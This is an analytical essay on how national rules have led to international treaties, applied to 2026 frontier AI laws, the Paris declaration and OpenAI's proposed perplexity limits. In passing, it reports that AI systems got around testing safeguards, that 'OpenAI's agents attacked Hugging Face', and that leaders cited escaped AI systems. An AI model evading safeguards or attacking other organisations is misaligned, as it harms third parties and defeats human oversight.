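The American government had wanted an anti-bribery treaty all along, but its earlier failures show that one country's support achieves little by itself. United Nations negotiations in the 1970s broke down over Cold War politics and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Members of the world trade system did not consider corruption a trade issue. The OECD adopted a general declaration in 1976 but did not act on it. As late as the 1990s, the British, French and German governments feared that their companies would lose arms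 and construction contracts.

They gave way for several reasons. Bribery scandals at home had made corruption an election issue in Europe. Economists had shown how much damage bribes do in poor countries, and in 1996 the World Bank stopped treating corruption as a political matter outside its remit. The campaign group Transparency International and the International Chamber of Commerce lobbied for the treaty. American officials also leaked embarrassing information about reluctant governments and threatened sanctions, according to The Conversation's *Getting real about foreign bribery*. Brewster thinks the United States was not mostly responsible for the change in attitudes, but that 20 years of American proposals had kept a negotiation going that others could use when attitudes changed.

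The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in February 1999. Each member must make bribing foreign officials a crime, and under Article 5 "considerations of national economic interest" must not influence its prosecutors. Like the Montreal Protocol, the Convention contained a safeguard against competition from countries that had not joined. It could not take effect until five of the ten largest exporting countries, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's exports, had ratified it.

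The treaty then strengthened the law it had come from. American authorities brought 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, more than ten times as many as in the previous 20 years. The ten largest fines averaged $484 million, compared with less than $10 million before. Brewster argues that prosecutors could now be strict with American companies because they could charge foreign companies too. Foreign companies received seven of the ten largest penalties. Part of the increase came from a 2002 law against corporate fraud, which gave prosecutors better tools.

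Other members were slower. Britain did not replace its Victorian-era bribery laws until 2010, years after signing, and France showed little interest in prosecuting anyone. The treaty set the same rule for every member, but American prosecutors did most of the enforcing for more than a decade.

### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. In February 1970 he added toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. The American programme had just succeeded after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, yet the government destroyed the whole stockpile within about three years and kept only defensive research. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out that the government decided to do this whether or not other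 countries followed.

Diplomats were considering a treaty before Nixon's decision. They had discussed chemical and biological weapons together for years without result. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, and in July 1969 it presented a draft treaty. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected that a separate treaty might intensify the race for chemical weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the United States gathered support for the British plan, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

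Companies played no part in this, so DeSombre's mechanism cannot explain it. The American government had reason to want its rivals to give up biological weapons too, but its position differed from that of a regulated company because it lost little by acting alone. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons would have been most useful to poorer countries that could not build a nuclear bomb. Nixon's renunciation helped the treaty by showing that a major military power thought it could do without these weapons. It also removed the suspicion that the United States meant to continue what it was asking others to stop.

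A company that loses contracts to a cheating rival will insist on some way of catching it. No such group pressed for inspections of biological laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't provide for any. Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and outsiders can hardly tell which it is doing without going inside. The British draft had provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union left it out. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

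Other arms treaties of the period included ways to check compliance, as Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law, points out in a 2021 introductory note to the Biological Weapons Convention on the UN's legal website. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected nuclear plants, and the superpowers used satellites and seismic instruments to monitor each other's nuclear forces. From 1975, when the Convention took effect, its members had only their own intelligence services to check whether others were complying.

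The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, as the UN General Assembly was endorsing the treaty. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told Congress that the programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments had little solid evidence until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviet government denied everything, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the country had not kept to the treaty.

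Historians disagree slightly about what the Soviet leaders believed. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suspect that the leaders never accepted that the American programme had ended, and that an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened their doubts. In his testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Inspections might have reassured the Soviet leaders if they really thought the Americans were cheating, but if they simply wanted the weapons, inspections might have exposed them or kept them from signing.

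In the 1990s, members tried to repair the treaty by negotiating a protocol on verification, but they failed. The Convention had 183 members in 2021, and it still has no inspectors.

### Human cloning: many bans and no treaty

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Governments quickly moved to ban human cloning. Germany already had a ban in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990. California passed one in 1997, Japan in 2000 and Britain in 2001. A binding Council of Europe protocol, which opened for signature in January 1998, also prohibits human cloning, but neither Britain nor Germany has joined it.

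In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations to ban reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned child. They limited the proposal to this because practically every government opposed reproductive cloning. Costa Rica, the United States and many other countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain cells for medical research and do not let it develop. Britain and several other countries permitted this research. Supporters of the wider ban refused to accept the narrower one as a first step because they thought it would imply that research cloning was acceptable.

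In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a treaty on human cloning. The delegates then gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The declaration is not binding, and each government can decide for itself which forms of cloning that wording covers. The British government voted against it and said it would not change its policy on research.

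No company had lost business because of the national bans, since none earned money by cloning children and no safe method existed. *L* was therefore zero, and DeSombre's mechanism could not operate. The commercial interest was in research cloning, and it worked against a broad treaty because countries that had invested in the research wanted to keep it legal. Governments and campaigners wanted a treaty on moral grounds, and those convictions made it hard for them to compromise. The dispute also blocked a federal law in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill.

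A treaty limited to reproductive cloning would have been possible if a few governments had voted differently, so the lack of an industry cannot fully explain why there was no treaty. It may explain why nobody revived the proposal afterwards. American exporters kept asking for a bribery treaty because they could lose contracts every year, whereas a government that banned reproductive cloning lost nothing when other countries did not ban it.

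### Recombinant DNA: rules that spread by copying

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to halt certain recombinant DNA experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the work. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on their conclusions.

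The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment, such as work with the genes for the most powerful toxins. They assigned the rest, according to risk, to one of four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed buildings with airlocks. The NIH could withdraw funding from those who disobeyed, but it had no power over companies that did not take its money.

Other countries adopted similar rules within a few years. Britain set up its own advisory group in 1976, and many governments copied the American or British guidelines with small changes. They did not need a treaty because the scientists involved knew each other, read the same journals and had helped write the first version.

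American researchers worried that colleagues in less strict laboratories would overtake them, but loosening the domestic rules was easier than agreeing on a treaty. As years of work failed to produce the feared microbes, the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and relaxed them further in the early 1980s. In the inequality, *b* was high because the agency that had made the rules could loosen them without a vote in Congress, and *L* was small because foreign laboratories followed much the same rules. The European Commission proposed a binding law for its member states in 1978, but by 1982 the governments had agreed only on a recommendation.

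International law later covered parts of the subject. The European Community adopted binding rules for work with genetically modified microbes in 1990. The Cartagena Protocol, a worldwide treaty of 2000, covers the movement of living modified organisms between countries, where the importing country has an obvious interest in what the exporter sends. Neither is a worldwide treaty on laboratory research. It isn't clear that the world needed one, since the danger that had prompted the guidelines turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. Relying on countries to copy the guidelines would have given much weaker protection if a single careless laboratory could have caused a catastrophe abroad.

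### When a national rule leads to a treaty

| National rule | What it forbade | Who pressed for an international rule | Worldwide or multilateral result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFC aerosols, 1978 | Most sprays with CFC propellants | Campaigners and the US government; producers from 1986 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, 1977 | Bribing foreign officials | Congress and presidents; most large exporters by 1994 | OECD Convention, 1997 |
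| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Making or keeping the weapons | The British and US governments | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| National bans on reproductive cloning, from 1990 | Creating a cloned child | France, Germany and, for a wider ban, the US and Costa Rica | Non-binding UN declaration, 2005 |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 | A few experiments; conditions for the rest | Hardly anyone | National copies, no treaty on laboratory research |

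DeSombre's mechanism explains much of the bribery treaty and part of the ozone treaty. It doesn't explain the treaty on biological weapons, so a national rule can lead to a treaty without it. The two cases without a treaty are consistent with the mechanism, because neither had an industry that was losing money to unregulated foreign competitors. The mechanism was slow even where it operated. Exporters spent about a decade trying to weaken the bribery law before they supported a treaty, and CFC producers resisted wider controls until a stricter American law seemed inevitable.

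The three treaties also differ from the failed treaty on cloning in that their supporters managed to separate a manageable subject from a larger dispute. The British separated biological weapons from chemical ones, and a treaty on chemical weapons followed only in 1993. The OECD Convention covers companies and people who pay bribes but not the foreign officials who take them, and the Montreal Protocol began with a short list of chemicals. France and Germany tried the same method with reproductive cloning and failed because their opponents regarded the separation itself as a concession.

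Other governments also had to be able to accept the rule without giving up much. European chemical companies could sell substitutes, European politicians wanted to look tough on corruption, and militaries with nuclear weapons could do without biological ones. When a government stood to lose too much, the treaty's supporters needed pressure or payment, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, the American threats over bribery, or the fund for developing countries. However, a government may also accept a rule readily because it does not intend to obey it, as in the Soviet case.

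It also mattered whether the national rule could be weakened. Companies asked for a treaty on bribery after they lost hope of weakening the law at home, whereas American biologists got their rules relaxed and did not need a treaty. A legislature that wants to create pressure for a treaty therefore has to convince companies that it will keep its own law even while foreign rivals have none. The American government did this with the bribery law partly by not enforcing it, and for 20 years the law stopped few bribes.

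Five cases can suggest such conditions but cannot prove that any of them is necessary. All five are well known, three of them because they ended in a treaty, and a fair test would also have to include the many national rules that never spread. The ozone treaty also depended on a discovery that nobody could have planned. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty required political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives to align. In 1997 they doubted that this would happen with climate change, where the costs would fall heavily on a few industries.

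Four of the five national rules banned something: a spray, a bribe, a weapon or the cloning of a child. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require plans and reports. They are more like the recombinant DNA guidelines, although those also prohibited a few experiments. Having to publish a framework drives few customers to foreign rivals without that duty, so the state laws give developers little reason to want a treaty, although AI companies may have other reasons. National rules can also shape what a treaty requires. Negotiators in the ozone talks started from what their own countries had already done, and American officials asked other governments to adopt the bribery ban that American companies already faced. If AI negotiators started from the three state laws, they would produce an international duty to write frameworks and report incidents, without any red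 line.

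## Whether national laws help or delay an international agreement

One view is that the frontier AI laws make a treaty on red lines more likely, because they give governments common definitions and offices that collect incident reports, and because companies that must obey the laws want their foreign rivals bound as well. Others claim that the laws delay a treaty. On this view, politicians who have passed a safety law feel less pressure to prohibit anything, and everyone gets used to each developer deciding how much risk is too much.

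Neither claim can be tested directly, because nobody can observe a world in which no country had legislated, but each has consequences that should be visible by now. If the laws help, we would expect international texts to borrow their definitions or give their regulators a role, and governments with such laws to be more willing to sign than governments without them. We would also expect companies to cite their own legal duties when asking for rules that bind foreign rivals. If the laws delay a treaty, we would expect some governments to cite their own law as a reason not to negotiate, demand for red lines to weaken after a law passes, and new proposals to let developers set the limit.

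Both claims could also be true of different treaties. National laws on incident reporting might make it easier to agree on an international reporting system but harder to agree on a ban on dangerous models.

### What governments signed in 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The appeal asks companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks UN members to explore a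 new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

Under this proposal, an international body rather than the developer would presumably set the thresholds. But crossing one would lead only to a meeting, and the leaders did not specify what its participants could forbid. The idea may not have come from the national laws, since ministers at the Seoul summit agreed to develop shared thresholds in May 2024, before the EU Code or any of the state laws existed.

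Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, many by video, and obtained a voluntary declaration on AI safety. Accounts differ on who signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, as does the Canadian government's list in *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026). *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. The three additional countries, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, all attended, so the Dutch ministry may have counted participants as signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists, and the United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither.

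Some press reports made the promises sound firmer than they are. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. The original text commits them only to having a means of stopping any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. It does not require them to use it, however great the danger. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported agreement on the need for an international governance framework. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", without the word "international".

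The Paris declaration's shutdown promise still goes beyond the American state laws, which don't require a shutdown mechanism, although SB 1047 would have required one. But the declaration is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024 because its signatories did not promise to set thresholds or to give up a model in the extreme case.

They committed themselves instead to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The optimists can point out that this includes national law in an international text, but the pessimists can reply that the commitment has no effect where national law sets no limit. California has no standard for acceptable risk, so a company there would have no obligation beyond its own framework. A government could also adopt standards that developers had written, because the standards need only be "recognized".

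There is little sign of shared definitions. The signatories saw value in aligning how they classify incidents, which suggests that existing laws have not produced a common classification. They built on the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and an international network of AI evaluation bodies, and did not mention the AI Act or any state law.

| Government | Frontier AI law in force | September appeal, at its launch | Paris declaration |
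|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Signed | Not signed |
| Finland | Yes, the EU's | Signed | Signed |
| France | Yes, the EU's | Not signed | Signed |
| Canada | No | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | No | Not signed | Accounts differ |
| United States | In some states only | Not signed | Not signed |
| China | No | Not signed | Not signed |

Having such a law is not closely linked to signing. Canada, which has no such law, signed, as did European governments that have one. The two countries that lead in frontier AI signed neither text, and they have the most to lose from a limit regardless of their own laws.

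### Whether any government argues from its own law

No government appears to have publicly cited its own frontier AI law as a reason to oppose a treaty, or proposed that law as the text for one.

The American government has other reasons for refusing. President Trump rejects stricter AI regulation because he wants to keep America's lead over China, according to Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI*. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that international rules should encourage the creation of AI, not stifle it, as Index's *Az Egyesült Államok nem írta alá a nyilatkozatot az etikus mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2025) reported. The administration was also trying to get rid of the state laws, so it could hardly have argued that they made a treaty unnecessary.

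At the same summit, von der Leyen promoted the AI Act as a single set of rules for dozens of countries, according to The Logic. This comes close to presenting the Act as a model, though for a common market rather than a worldwide agreement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closest to the opposite argument. After the November meeting, she stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). But she was defending national differences in general, and she also wanted countries to cooperate more on assessing risks.

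Some of the governments asking for international rules have no frontier AI law of their own. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to advance international standards when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. Singapore's Lawrence Wong signed the September appeal because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards "will require international cooperation" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

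Silence is weak evidence, however. A government that considers its own law sufficient can simply stay away from negotiations and need not explain why.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, although neither has a national law requiring developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Straits Times reported that senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel may help the governments warn each other, but it does not require either to prohibit anything.

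### What OpenAI wants its rivals to accept

OpenAI has asked for both national rules and common limits. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States, according to Reuters. Such rules would bind its American competitors but not a laboratory in China.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start.

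Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, made this a company position on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first principle they proposed would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

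OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. A better model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

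According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a total probability of 10^−60, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 80. They predict the passage equally well, yet their perplexities are about 4.0 and 5.6. If the limit were 5, only the first would have crossed it. Perplexity also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could become more dangerous without approaching the limit. OpenAI has published its figures over time, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

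In one respect, the proposal resembles a red line more than any of the laws do, because a developer could not stay within the limit by adding filters or customer checks, which do not change a model's perplexity. Every company would also face the same limit. But the first limit would hold only until monitoring had improved enough, and the second principle again lets developers proceed if they can show safeguards. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. If the companies negotiated the numbers among themselves, developers would still set the line, but jointly rather than individually.

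OpenAI's reason is close to what the optimists expect. It wrote that without shared standards, more cautious companies could find themselves "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it complained that it had paused training in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. But no law had required that pause, so a company can evidently want its rivals bound because of a burden it took on voluntarily, with national legislation playing at most a small part.

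The behaviour of Google and Meta supports this reading. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, they are based in California, and SB 53 almost certainly binds all four. If the law had made companies want international rules, it should have affected Google and Meta too, but neither signed the Paris declaration.

Anthropic still mainly seeks action from legislatures. A few hours before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented proposals for laws on the pace of frontier development. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

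### Campaigners ask for both

Campaigners for red lines mainly complain that the existing laws are too weak, and they do not treat these laws as a substitute for an international agreement. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, helps run the Global Call for AI Red Lines. When the European Commission announced plans to simplify the AI Act, CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles* objected that AI providers would become judges in their own case because they could exempt their own systems.

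CeSIA applied a similar standard to the Paris declaration. Stanciuc reports that it called the text too weak and demanded powers to suspend development. The declaration gives no authority that power. Two other safety organisations, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the non-profit SaferAI, were more willing to accept the text as it was and signed it.

In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA argues for an international agency that would set and verify common red lines. It expects companies to abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. It also reports that 145 professors in Germany demanded binding safety rules and an international agreement with red lines. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for international red lines. Pause IA planned a march in Paris on 14 November to demand a treaty. According to Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA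 va traverser Paris*, the route runs from the American embassy to the Chinese one, which suggests that the organisers see those two countries as the obstacle to a treaty.

France and Germany have been subject to the AI Act's rules on frontier models since August 2025, so the continuing demand there for international red lines counts against the idea that a law satisfies people. A French poll in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* found large majorities across the political spectrum for international red lines and for compulsory independent audits. However, respondents could support everything on the list, so the poll does not show whether they would still press for red lines once they had the audits.

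National laws may also hold back a campaign less visibly, by taking up its staff's time. Segerie, CeSIA's director, leads seven people who divide their work between French policy, the EU's AI Act and the red lines initiative (Segerie, 2026). He contributed to all three rounds of drafting of the EU Code and will help to evaluate manipulation risks for the AI Office until 2028. This work gives him expertise that treaty negotiators would need, but it also takes time he could spend on a treaty.

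### Cause and timing

Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that month. Both events came before the leaders' September appeal, so timing alone cannot show which one prompted it. The leaders cited escaped and misbehaving AI systems, not legislation, which is some evidence that the attack influenced them more than the law did.

The laws might still have contributed by revealing the incidents. California's law did not, because the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. EU law is more likely to have had some influence, because OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public.

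BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that the United States refused to sign a statement on AI at the Paris summit of February 2025. None of these laws' duties on frontier developers had taken effect by then, so the laws cannot have caused the country's original opposition to international rules, though they could still prolong it. The principle that developers set their own limits also came before the laws. Anthropic had followed it in 2023 and the Seoul signatories had accepted it in 2024, but legislatures made it harder to replace by writing it into law.

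New York is the clearest example of a weaker law displacing a prohibition. California's SB 53 gave Governor Hochul an alternative to signing or vetoing New York's ban on unsafe deployment. But Governor Newsom had vetoed California's own ban when he had no such alternative, so New York's might have failed anyway. The example also involves only American states, and diplomats may behave differently from governors.

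The wording of the Paris declaration is only slight evidence that national laws delay a treaty, because governments unwilling to prohibit anything would probably write such a text with or without those laws. Suppose the chance of such a declaration was 60% if the laws delay a treaty and 50% if they help. Someone who initially thought delay was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to about 55%.

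Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may provide a better test. If Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the American government could use the talks to propose it as a model, or it could cite the Act as a reason to refuse anything stricter.
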